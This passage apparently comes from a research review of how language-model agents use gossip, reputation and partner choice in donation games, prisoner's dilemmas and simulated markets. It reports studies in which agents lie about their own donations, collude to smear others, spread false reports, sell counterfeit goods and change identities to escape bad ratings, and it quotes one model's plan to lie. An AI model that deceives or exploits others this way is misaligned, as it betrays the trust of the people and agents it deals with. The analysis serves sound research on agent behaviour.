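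Most models praised donors who gave. When a donor refused, the reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while the chat models mostly commented neutrally. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter refusals.

This comparison depends on very few models, because the most cooperative groups had almost no refusals for agents to comment on. The cooperation rates in the table imply that about 97% of refusals in the reasoning groups came from Kimi and Qwen, and about 75% of those in the chat groups came from Gemini. If the published tone shares pool all messages, they mainly compare Kimi and Qwen with Gemini. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma, where reasoning models responded to defection with a negative tone (mocking, complaint or criticism) 43% of the time, compared with 38% for chat models.

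Better evidence comes from a test in which every model faced an agent that always refused to donate. Both families then used mainly negative tones, and the reasoning models were harsher.

Harsh words don't seem necessary for cooperation. The next donor can still learn from a neutral message that someone refused, and three of the four chat models gave at least 94% of the time in the main runs. Criticism may have other uses, however. In Chen's experiments with groups of agents, a public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired a betrayal better than an apology or compensation did.

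### Replacing words with a single digit

To see what effect the words had, Zhu and colleagues let recipients send only a 0 or a 1. In one condition, they told all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning. In the other, they gave the digits no agreed meaning.

Without an agreed meaning, cooperation fell from 98% to 20% for o4-mini, 94% to 10% for Llama, 73% to 3% for Kimi, 69% to 19% for Qwen and 60% to 26% for Gemini. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave 82% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat 87% and GPT-4o Mini 99%.

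In one exchange between o4-mini agents, the donor refused to give because nobody had established what the signals meant, so a good signal might bring no reward. The recipient then sent a 0 to mark the refusal, which is the convention the donor could have relied on. Even if recipients use the obvious code, it gives donors a reason to give only if they expect other agents to read it the same way.

Once the agents shared a convention, the four most cooperative models did as well with digits as with words. The other four did worse than with words:

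- Llama gave 81% of the time instead of 94%.
- Kimi gave 56% instead of 73%.
- Gemini gave 47% instead of 60%.
- Qwen gave 36% instead of 69%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace open-ended messages. The evidence for this is weak when the digits have an agreed meaning, because each of the four drops is at most about 1.2 standard errors. The evidence that agents need a shared meaning is much stronger. Praise and criticism already have a shared meaning for the models, which have learned from human writing what these words imply about a person. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation they observed may depend partly on such learned assumptions.

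### False reports

Some messages in the log were false. A Gemini agent thanked Jack for cooperating after he had given nothing. A Qwen agent received a gift from Jack but announced that he had refused to give, and urged others not to help him. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Gemini and Qwen had the two lowest cooperation rates in the main runs, and false messages may be one reason.

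Recipients in the game have no incentive either to lie or to be honest. In the cooperative equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, a recipient's later income depends on what others say about it, not on what it says about the donor. Honesty is more fragile when agents can benefit from lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of agents in a competitive sustainability game, concludes that sharing information may not be enough to sustain collective action when agents can gain by misrepresenting it. Motives also seem to matter among people, as the title of *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* suggests.

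Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate abuse in two ways, first by adding an agent that always refused to donate and never sent messages. The other agents gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. This decline is evidence that donors respond to what they read. The fully cooperative groups could not provide such evidence.

However, the test leaves out the hardest problem in judging reputations. The greedy agent is silent, so it never complains about donors who refuse it, and they don't have to justify refusing. Refusing is also easy because a gift to a silent recipient earns no praise.

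In the second test, two colluding agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents earned more than the colluders. This is fairly easy to achieve, because the recipient of a gift gains five times what the giver loses. In a group of nine where the seven regular agents always give to one another, each earns about 12 units, minus whatever it gives to the colluders. Each colluder earns about 17.5 units if the regular agents always give to it. The colluders therefore fall behind once the regular agents give to them less than about 65% of the time.

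The rules also limit the damage colluders can do. If only recipients can send messages and no pair meets twice, the two colluders can exchange at most one false compliment. A regular agent meets each colluder once and is the donor in about half of those meetings, so on average it receives about one smear, alongside roughly three honest reports. Colluders who could post freely, or who made up a larger share of the group, would be a harder test.

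Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents check public reports against their own experience. In this game, agents can do this only indirectly, because a donor has never met its current partner. An agent that gave and then reads that it refused knows that the recipient lied, and it can distrust that recipient's reports about others. It can also compare reports from several recipients. Researchers have suggested similar checks for people. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines cross-checking as a way to keep reputations credible, and Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, suggest that people use multiple sources to judge whether gossip is true.

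### Agents that can leave a partner

Agents can respond to another agent's bad reputation by refusing to help it, which *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* calls indirect reciprocity, or by avoiding it as a partner, which the paper calls partner selection. ALIGN assigns partners, so its donors can only give or refuse. RepuNet, Ren and colleagues' system, also lets agents choose whom to deal with again.

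RepuNet has 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. The prompts describe ten as rational and self-interested, willing to gain at others' expense, and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. All the agents start without ties. After meeting a partner, an agent writes a short description of the partner's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to form or keep a tie. It also describes its own reputation.

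The agent then decides whether to gossip about the partner and, if so, picks one listener. The listener rates the gossip on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible", taking into account the gossiper's reputation and the amount of past gossip it found unreliable. The listener then updates its opinion of the partner and can cut an existing tie with it, but can't form a tie with an agent it has never met.

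Ren and colleagues used three scenarios:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in Jung and colleagues' single-round test with strangers.
- **Voluntary participation.** Residents decide whether to join an energy-saving programme that benefits the community but inconveniences them. They can change their minds every five rounds, after talking to others.
- **Investment.** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can keep the agreement or break it.

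The table shows average cooperation rates over the last five rounds, in percent, across five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Participation | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93 ± 4 | 85 ± 3 | 98 ± 2 |
| Reputation only | 90 ± 4 | 81 ± 4 | 96 ± 1 |
| Gossip only | 46 ± 21 | 29 ± 7 | 26 ± 34 |
| Neither | 9 ± 7 | 19 ± 6 | 17 ± 8 |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. The full system raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

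Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points when agents also kept written reputations. Without written reputations, it added 37 points in the prisoner's dilemma, although the runs varied a lot. Gossip and written reputations therefore seem to be partial substitutes in that game. Gossip alone added little in the other two scenarios.

### What reputation, partner choice and personality contribute

The reputation component could account for the difference between 9% and 90% in two ways. It gives agents information about whom to trust, and after each encounter it also prompts them to assess their own trustworthiness and willingness to help others, and to write down the result. An agent that has just described itself as trustworthy may cooperate to be consistent, even if nobody else ever reads the description. Removing reputation removes both the information and this repeated reminder. Keeping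 the descriptions of partners but dropping the self-descriptions would separate the two effects.

Partner choice could have raised cooperation in two ways. The threat of losing partners may have made selfish agents cooperate more. Or cooperators may have mostly played with one another while defectors lost partners and played less often, which would raise the share of cooperative moves without changing anyone's behavior. Ren and colleagues' network diagrams show cooperators forming dense clusters and isolating agents with poor reputations, but the diagrams come from single runs. None of the four conditions removes only the freedom to cut ties, so the table can't show how much that freedom matters.

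The altruistic personalities were clearly not enough to sustain cooperation. If ten altruists had always cooperated and everyone had played equally often, the cooperation rate would have been at least 50%. It was 9% without reputation and gossip, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating, probably after selfish partners exploited them. By the same reasoning, when the rate was 93%, the selfish agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, unless they played much less often than the altruists.

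The altruists may still have been necessary, because they gave the rest of the group someone worth cooperating with in the early rounds. Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for including them, because their presence leaves open whether self-interested agents could have cooperated without them. Running RepuNet with 20 selfish agents would answer this.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on partner choice without gossip. Eight agents connected in a network played 16 rounds. Each agent either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or gave nothing to anyone. Agents could then keep, drop or add ties based on others' last moves. Dropping a tie was the only way to punish one neighbour without hurting the rest.

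Groups of Mistral agents always cooperated, groups of Llama 3 agents nearly always did, and both tended to gain ties. Gemma 3 groups lost ties, and their cooperation ranged from 19% to 76% depending on the type of network they started in. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the highest rate to the random structure of the network where it occurred. But in the runs that mixed models, that type of network also started with the fewest ties per agent, 2.5 compared with 6.25 in the type where Gemma groups cooperated least. If the Gemma groups started from similar networks, they gave up less than half as much per round by cooperating in the sparser one. The study also had no condition with fixed ties, so cooperative models may have kept more partners without partner choice making them more cooperative.

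Computer simulations provide clearer evidence that choosing partners can matter. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, agents played public goods games, gossiped and excluded those with bad reputations. In smaller groups, cooperation stayed high when few members were fixed in advance but fell to zero as the share of fixed members grew, so gossip was of little use to agents who couldn't avoid those they had heard about.

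### Why gossip mattered more in one experiment

The two headline results come from different tests. Zhu and colleagues added gossip to a game in which donors had no other information about their partners. Ren and colleagues removed gossip from a system that still had written reputations and let agents drop partners. Cooperation there was already 90% without gossip, so gossip could have added at most 10 points. The closer match to ALIGN's comparison is adding gossip alone to a system with neither component, which raised cooperation from 9% to 46%.

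The most important difference in design is probably that RepuNet agents can keep a tie and meet the same partner again, while no pair in ALIGN meets twice. A RepuNet agent that has been cheated can therefore protect itself without hearing from anyone else. This makes direct reciprocity possible in RepuNet but not in ALIGN. Direct reciprocity worked much better than reputation in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

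Gossip also reaches more agents in ALIGN, where each message goes to the whole group. In RepuNet, it reaches one of the 18 agents who are neither the gossiper nor the subject. This matters because, under the condition qb > c from Nowak and Sigmund's model, giving benefits an agent with ALIGN's payoffs only if the next donor has more than a 20% chance of knowing what the agent did. One public message raises that chance to 100%, whereas it would take four separate reports to randomly chosen listeners to pass 20%.

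Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, directly varied how widely agents shared their opinions of each other, from private opinions to gossip among neighbours to opinions shared with everyone, and found that this affected cooperation in two games. However, the agents were programs that learn by trial and error, and their own reputations counted towards their rewards, so they had an incentive to improve their reputations even if no other agent acted on them.

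ALIGN requires agents to report after every donation decision, while RepuNet lets them stay silent. In the participation scenario, about 90% of RepuNet agents' gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, but the positive gossip may largely reflect good behavior, since 85% of agents were taking part by the end. Praise for cooperating agents did little to warn others about the few who did not cooperate.

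Running RepuNet with ALIGN's ban on repeat meetings would directly test whether its agents can cooperate without gossip because they rely on their own experience of their partners. If so, cooperation without gossip should fall well below 90%. If it stayed high, the written self-assessments would more likely be the reason, because they are the only part of the reputation system that would still be useful when partners never meet again.

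## Whether agents look after their own standing

The DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner donors that gave every time when recipients could report on them were probably protecting their reputations. But agents that are simply generous would have done the same. To distinguish these motives, researchers have to vary how much donors benefit from a good reputation and see whether giving changes.

### Three tests

An agent manages its standing strategically if it weighs the cost of an act now against the effect of its reputation on later income. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, set out this trade-off for AI agents that compete for paid work. Clients cannot observe an agent's ability directly, so they judge it by past results, reviews and test scores, and they offer more to agents with better histories. Bad work today therefore carries a reputation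 cost, which is the income the agent loses later. An agent that takes this cost into account should pass three tests:

- Its conduct changes when others will learn of it.
- Its conduct changes with how much future there is to gain from.
- These changes go in the direction that pays, so the agent gives when a good name is worth more than the gift costs and refuses when it is worth less.

A model that gives to everyone has a spotless reputation, but it fails the tests for looking after its standing if it would give just as readily in secret or in the last round. In an endless public game, it would look the same as a strategic agent, since both would give every time. A model that mentions reputation in its reasoning but acts the same way in every condition also fails, because its behavior does not depend on how much a good reputation can benefit it.

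A strategic agent should refuse to give when it has nothing to gain. But a model that never gives would also refuse, so the refusal is evidence of strategy only if the model gives when a good reputation would benefit it. Passing the tests is not a sign of good character, because a strategic agent can build a good reputation and then cheat once that reputation is of little further use.

People seem to pass the second test. In one experiment that Milinski reviews, players' contributions to a common pot collapsed once they knew that no more donation rounds would follow.

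### When others will learn of it

Image concern is how much more an agent cooperates when told that future partners will see its move. Jung and colleagues measured it in single-round trials with strangers. In half of the trials, they told the agent that future partners would see its move, and that its public score would rise by one if it cooperated and fall by one if it defected. In the other half, they told it that its move was anonymous and would leave no record. The cooperation rate was 0.116 higher in the public trials than in the anonymous ones for the reasoning models, and 0.039 higher for the instruction-tuned chat models.

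Only the reasoning models cooperated more in public than in private by a margin clearly larger than chance would explain. If each family's result comes from 500 public and 500 private trials, the reasoning models' gap is more than three standard errors, while the chat models' gap is little more than one. At some partner scores, the chat models cooperated more in private. Both families responded far more to a partner's record than to whether a trial was public.

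No trial was followed by another round, so no future opponent saw the moves. The models were responding to a stated consequence and might not look after their record over a whole game. The public notice also stated that cooperating would earn a point, which indicated the approved move, while the private notice gave no such hint. A model that picks whatever the instructions seem to favour would produce the same gap. Awarding the point in a score that nobody else can see would separate this explanation from concern for reputation.

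Messages had much larger effects in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. But messages also inform donors about their partners, so these effects may reflect both donors' concern for their own image and their reactions to their partners' reputations.

An audience can influence models outside cooperation games too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) told each of six models that it was one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The model privately preferred one fruit, and the colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. The researchers also told it, in one sentence, either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each person's vote. When the models had asked four colleagues, four of the six switched to the colleagues' choice more often if the ballot was public.

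GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot alone. It switched its vote much more often when Bito and colleagues told it that the vote would count in its performance review, or that it would keep working with the same people. This looks more like strategy than a general dislike of standing out, because visibility mattered only when somebody might act on what they saw. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to none of these changes. It also ignored a statement that its colleagues in the scenario had inspected the room, so it may have given other people's opinions little weight in general.

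The experiment ran each condition 120 times, but it used only two versions of the question, with the fruits swapped, and most of the models ran with little or no randomness. The results could change with a different vote or different wording. They do show that an agent can protect its standing without being more generous, in this case by voting against its own preference.

### When there is a future to gain from

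Zhu and colleagues ran two versions of the donation game with messages. They told agents in one version that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, and in the other that it would go on indefinitely. In the indefinite version, they also varied the discount factor γ.

A gift costs 1 unit and brings the recipient 5, so the threshold c/b is 0.2. At γ = 0.1, the most that a gift can earn back is

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²) ≈ 0.5,

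or about half its cost. A strategic donor should therefore refuse at 0.1, but has a reason to give at 0.5 or 0.99 if it expects others to reward a good name. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors gave, with standard errors over five runs. The game with a known end used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | Known end | Endless, γ = 0.1 | Endless, γ = 0.5 | Endless, γ = 0.99 |
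|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 27 ± 13 | 90 ± 9 | 94 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96 ± 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 ± 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 50 ± 25 | 62 ± 22 | 60 ± 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54 ± 15 | 24 ± 19 | 1 ± 1 | 94 ± 3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 52 ± 14 | 65 ± 22 | 73 ± 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 0 | 80 ± 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 4 ± 4 | 36 ± 21 | 69 ± 24 |
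| o4-mini | 2 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 97 ± 1 | 98 ± 2 |

Telling agents when the game would end nearly eliminated giving in six models, including all four reasoning models. GPT-4o Mini kept giving, and Llama still gave about half the time. Since the six models' rates were near zero, their agents must have refused from the first round, as backward induction implies they should. Human players, by contrast, usually cooperate at first and stop as the end approaches, according to laboratory studies that Jung and colleagues cite.

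The models may not have reached this conclusion without help. The standard hints about equilibria include advice to start from the last round and work backwards when a game has a known end, which is close to stating the answer. Zhu and colleagues report runs without the hints only for the endless games, so it is unclear how many models would have refused to donate in games with a known end if they had not been given the hints.

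The discount factor is a harder test because the agent has to work out what the number implies. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini clearly passed. They almost never gave at 0.1, but at 0.5 they gave 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat changed nearly as much, although it is a chat model. Qwen also gave more as future rewards counted for more, but its results varied a lot between runs. Kimi and Gemini gave about half the time even when future gains could not make up for a gift, and their increases are within the error. Llama's changes do not follow the incentives, since it gave less at 0.5 than at 0.1 and more in the game with a known end than at either value.

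GPT-4o Mini mentioned reputation, but reputation had no visible effect on how often it gave. It gave at least 96% of the time in every column of the table. In one reflection, it wrote that lying about its action could damage its reputation with the recipient, Kate, who might not trust it in the future, even though the rules said that the two would never meet again.

In the prisoner's dilemma without messages, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 23% of the time when the game had a known end and 91% when it was endless. Nobody could learn what an agent had done, so cooperating brought no later benefit in either case, and the length of the game should not have mattered. The description of an endless game may simply have made cooperation seem appropriate.

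In their written reflections, two donors reasoned differently about the same endless game with messages. A DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner donor gave because defecting "provides an immediate gain of 1 but leads to a bad reputation", while a Gemini donor refused because it saw "no mechanism for future retaliation or reward based on current actions". The Gemini donor was right that it would not meet the same partner again, but it overlooked the public messages, which made such retaliation or reward possible.

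Another DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner donor estimated the values of giving and refusing at γ = 0.5. It valued giving at about 2 units, which matches the formula for a stream of gifts, (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) = 1.5/0.75 = 2. It valued refusing at −0.333, which is what an agent would earn if it refused once and then kept giving while receiving nothing. This value is too low, because an agent in that position could stop giving and earn 0. Giving is still the better choice after this correction.

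### A shorter future and more cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 70%, 80% or 90% in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and visible records. Agents cooperated more when the chance was lower. This seems to contradict the results above, since agents with fewer future rounds to benefit from should, if anything, cooperate less.

The scoring may explain part of this. Each round is weighted by the chance of reaching it, so a lower chance of another round gives early rounds more weight. If cooperation starts high and then declines, this raises the score even when agents behave the same way. In the earlier example of a group whose cooperation falls from 80% to 21%, the weighted average is about 50% when the chance of another round is 70%, 42% when it is 80% and 35% when it is 90%.

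This would also fit their finding that the chance of another round made no difference when agents kept the same partner. If cooperation with a fixed partner stays level from round to round, weighting the rounds differently doesn't change the score. Reporting unweighted cooperation rates for each round would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring.

Agents could also become more cautious when they expect to deal with strangers for longer. The comparison is a weak test of strategy anyway, because an agent in this game has a reason to protect its record whenever the chance of another round exceeds 50%. All three settings are above that threshold, so a strategic agent could reasonably cooperate in all of them. The discount factors of 0.1 and 0.5 in the donation game are on opposite sides of the threshold, so they are better evidence about whether agents consider future rounds.

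### A reminder about the long run

Some models may neglect the future because they consider only one round at a time. Jung and colleagues found this in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, which played 30-round games against a single program. In one game, the model let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. Cooperating would earn 3p points on average and defecting 4p + 1, so it chose to defect. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how defecting now affects p in later rounds.

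Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total score. With the reminder, Qwen kept cooperating with generous programs but quickly stopped cooperating with extortionate ones, and the gap between its cooperation with the two rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B, whose gap went from −0.12 to −0.10.

Some of Qwen's new behavior still lowered its own score. It punished the extortionate programs by refusing to cooperate, but always cooperating with them earns more points than mutual defection.

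In their conclusion, Jung and colleagues describe the reminder as a statement that current actions influence future reputations, but its text does not mention reputation. They tested it with fixed partners and in groups of five whose members could not recognise former partners. In the groups, too, it led Qwen to cooperate more and defect later. They did not use it in the reputation trials. Adding it to the public and private trials would show whether it also increases image concern.

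### When donors can describe their own conduct

An agent can protect its reputation by behaving well or by lying. Zhu and colleagues tested this by letting donors in the endless game publish their own reports of what they had done. Recipients still reported too, so a donor who refused to give but claimed to have given could be contradicted. The table compares giving with and without these self-reports and gives the share of self-reports that were true, all in percent.

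| Model | Gave without self-reports | Gave with self-reports | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 ± 2 | 73 ± 22 | 88 ± 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 ± 1 | 92 ± 5 | 91 ± 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 ± 22 | 71 ± 13 | 90 ± 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 ± 3 | 15 ± 7 | 15 ± 7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 ± 16 | 22 ± 13 | 49 ± 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 ± 24 | 0 | 36 ± 13 |
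| o4-mini | 98 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 | 97 ± 1 |

Llama, Qwen and Kimi misreported most often. Donors have no obvious reason to deny having given, so most false reports were presumably refusals presented as gifts. If all of them were, Llama lied about every refusal, Qwen and Kimi about roughly two thirds of theirs, and Gemini about one third. GPT-4o Mini reported accurately 91% of the time, but it gave 92% of the time, so it probably lied about most of its few refusals.

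These lies suggest that the models cared about their standing, since an agent indifferent to its reputation would have no reason to hide a refusal. Llama's giving rate also fell from 94% to 15% once it could report its own actions, which suggests the same thing. A donor that gave out of general kindness would have no reason to stop, but one that gave to earn a good report might stop if it thought a false claim would work as well. The rule change could also have prompted the models to consider lying, since it made lying possible for donors.

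In the first round, one Qwen donor explained its plan to make a false claim. It wrote that the recipient would contradict the claim but later agents would not know whom to believe, and that nobody could credibly punish it because no agent had a history yet. A strategic donor should have drawn the opposite conclusion, because a good record established in the first round has the most time to bring benefits.

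Zhu and colleagues conclude that refusing and lying were short-sighted because they lowered the agents' long-term payoffs. Qwen agents earned nothing, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents earned a discounted total of about 15 units each. But this compares whole groups, and in a group where everybody refuses regardless of the reports, no single agent would gain by giving or telling the truth. Placing one liar in an otherwise honest group would show whether lying raises the liar's own payoff.

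### Do reasoning models cooperate for the sake of reputation?

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models cooperate when a long-term reputation makes it worthwhile and refuse when it does not. For this to be true, the models must give because others will learn of it, stop when a good reputation would gain them less than they give up, and expect other agents to reward a good reputation. The stronger claim that the models' explanations reveal this motive holds only if their written reasoning describes what actually drives their choices.

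None of the four models ever gave without messages, which is strong evidence that reports make them give. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner gave even at the start, when the log was empty, so information about partners cannot be the whole reason. Three other reasoning models showed a smaller effect in the public and private trials with strangers, where partner scores covered the same range in both conditions.

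Not all the models stop giving when a good reputation can't earn back what they give. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini refused almost every time, both when the game had a known end and when the discount factor was low (γ = 0.1). Qwen did too, although it gave less reliably when giving could be profitable. Kimi refused when the game had a known end but gave 52% of the time at the low discount factor, where giving would lose it money even with a perfect reputation. It may have applied the textbook result for finite games without working out what the discount factor implied.

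Incentives alone do not explain why the models expect a reward, since universal refusal is also an equilibrium when reports are public. In the experiment with single-digit messages, o4-mini mostly refused when the digits had no agreed meaning and gave almost every time when they had one, as expected of an agent that gives only if it thinks others will recognise and reward a gift. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner usually gave even without an agreed meaning, so it either assumed that others would understand the signals or relied less on them. In the main game, the models may have expected a reward partly because they read in the rules that future agents may base their behavior on past messages.

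The written reasoning is the weakest part of the argument. In its favour, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's reflections change with the discount factor in the same way as its actions, and one contains a mostly correct calculation. Tewolde and colleagues found that explanations often mentioned trust or influence over other players in games with fixed partners or reputations, but rarely in games with mediators or contracts.

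However, the instructions encouraged such explanations. Zhu and colleagues reminded donors of the public log and of their total payoff, and in the main runs also asked them to justify their choice by equilibrium reasoning. A model could repeat these ideas after choosing an action for other reasons. GPT-4o Mini appealed to reputation even though its giving did not vary with how much a reputation could earn it.

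Without the reflections that agents carried from round to round, only Kimi and Qwen stopped giving. This is only indirect evidence about whether agents look after their own standing. The reflections affected what these two models did, but may not have described their reasons accurately. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini kept giving, but they could still reason afresh before each choice, so their giving does not show that reasoning was irrelevant.

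Bito and colleagues measured how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B shifted when the ballot became public and when the model's colleagues became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two shifts pointed in different directions, even though both changes can lead the model to follow the group. The researchers suggest that the model may represent social pressure and useful information differently. But any two unrelated sentences might also shift the activity in different directions, so the comparison needs a control with sentences that have nothing to do with either change.

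A more direct test would be to edit the donor's reasoning. If a donor writes that refusing will ruin its reputation, researchers could change that sentence to say that nobody will read the report, then let the model continue to a decision. If the donor still gave, the original sentence was probably not the reason for the donation.

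## How agents exploit reputations

Reputation exploitation means using a good reputation, or a gap in the system that records reputations, to gain at a partner's expense. An agent may maintain a good reputation only to profit from it later. Most of the evidence about language models comes from simulated markets, where a buyer pays before it knows what it has bought.

### Four forms of exploitation

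An agent can exploit a partner known to be trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma that Jung and colleagues used, an agent whose partner always cooperates earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, in which case the partner gets nothing. This cannot happen in a donation game, because the recipient makes no choice and loses nothing when a donor refuses. The nearest equivalent is accepting donations from agents who give to everybody while giving nothing in return.

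An agent can also exploit its own good reputation by cheating just before it leaves. Suppose a seller makes one sale per round for ten rounds, earns $4 from an honest sale and $6 from a dishonest one, and loses all its customers once it cheats. It earns $6 in total if it cheats in round one, $40 if it never cheats, and $42 if it cheats only in round ten. In a donation game with a known last round, a player can do the same by giving until its final turn as donor and then refusing. But most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested with a known ending refused from the start, so they never built a good reputation to exploit.

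An agent can also escape a bad reputation by changing its name. If the same seller can do this without penalty each time it cheats, and buyers trust newcomers, it earns $60. If it loses a round of sales with each change, it can cheat only five times and earns $30, less than it would earn honestly. Researchers could let players in a donation game change their names, but neither Vallinder and Hughes nor Zhu and colleagues did so.

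Finally, an agent can corrupt the record. In a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, a donor who gives and then receives a gift gains 2 in total. A donor who refuses, but gets the refusal recorded as a gift, gains 4 when it receives one. Agents in donation games have already corrupted records by lying in their self-reports and by colluding to praise each other.

### Partners with a perfect score

In Jung and colleagues' single-round test, models generally cooperated more with strangers who had higher public scores. But when their own move was anonymous, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with the top score of +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so can't hurt their own reputation.

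The evidence for this is very weak. Each score had only about 45 anonymous trials. If models cooperate about 80% of the time, two groups of 45 have to differ by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. But Jung and colleagues describe the deviation as small. Each version also has ten pairs of neighbouring scores to compare, so a reversal in at least one would not be surprising.

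The payoffs don't explain the dip well either, since the gain from defecting rises only from 1.9 to 2 points when a partner is certain to cooperate rather than 90% likely to. Several hundred anonymous trials at each of the two scores would settle whether the dip is real.

### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which sellers could cheat in several of these ways. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's public count of positive and negative ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

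High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to a buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2, sold for $3 and were worth $4. The platform set prices by advertised quality, which gave the following gains per unit.

| What the seller does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
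| Sells high quality as low | −$1 | $9 |

Each seller could spend up to $18 on production in a round. That paid for four high-quality units, which earned $16 if sold honestly, or nine low-quality units, which earned $54 if sold as high quality.

Bad ratings had no effect on sales. Each buyer had $60 to spend per round, and buyers bought every unit that sellers listed, so a seller who cheated kept selling at the same price. The results therefore cannot show whether ratings discourage cheating when buyers have to choose between sellers. Buyers still gained about $2.60 on average from each unit advertised as high quality, even though about 17% of those units were counterfeit.

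Lei and colleagues told sellers that their sole objective was to maximise profit, but the sellers cheated far less than would have been most profitable. All ten sellers would have earned $5,400 per run if they had cheated at full capacity. They earned $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have earned by making four high-quality units every round and selling them honestly. Counterfeits made up only 13% of sales. The sellers may have believed that ratings mattered, because the instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

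### What sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round of a ratings-only market. Each question described a situation and offered an exploitative option and a non-exploitative one. The answers did not go into the sellers' memory, so they could not directly influence later decisions. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploitative option, with standard deviations over five runs.

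| Situation in the question | Exploitative option | Chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| This is the last round | Switch to low quality to maximise profit | 100 |
| The seller has many bad reviews | Return under a new identity | 63.4 ± 10.4 |
| Buyers cannot see any history yet | Sell low quality while buyers are "blind" | 43.4 ± 14.0 |
| A high reputation is valuable | Cut prices to gain ratings quickly | 23.2 ± 7.6 |
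| Ratings appear after a delay | Act dishonestly before being caught | 16.2 ± 4.3 |

These are shares of answers, not of sellers. Each seller answered the same question ten times per run, and one of those times the question began with a statement that the market had just opened.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit weaknesses in the rating system without being told to. The interviews are poor evidence for this because the questions describe the weakness and suggest how to use it. The question about new identities describes sellers as having bad reviews "due to your past fraudulent behavior", whether or not they have ever cheated. A seller that picks an option matching this description may not have thought of the plan on its own.

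The wording of the options may also explain part of the ranking. The option that all sellers chose mentions low quality and profit but not deception. Selling low-quality goods at the low price would be honest. The least popular option describes the plan as dishonest and mentions being caught. The price-cutting option was not possible in this market. An open question, such as asking sellers what they plan to do next round and why, would avoid suggesting an answer.

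The sellers' ordinary instructions also contained hints about how to cheat, although nobody told the sellers to do so. The instructions allowed sellers to advertise any quality, showed the profit from selling low quality as high, and listed returning with a fresh reputation among the available actions.

### What sellers actually did

In the runs that Lei and colleagues report alongside the interviews, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeit units, about 26% of everything they listed. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. Changing identities may have cost them money. Their instructions allowed one action per round, so a seller that took a new identity probably gave up a round of sales, and a clean record brought no extra customers because everything on the market sold.

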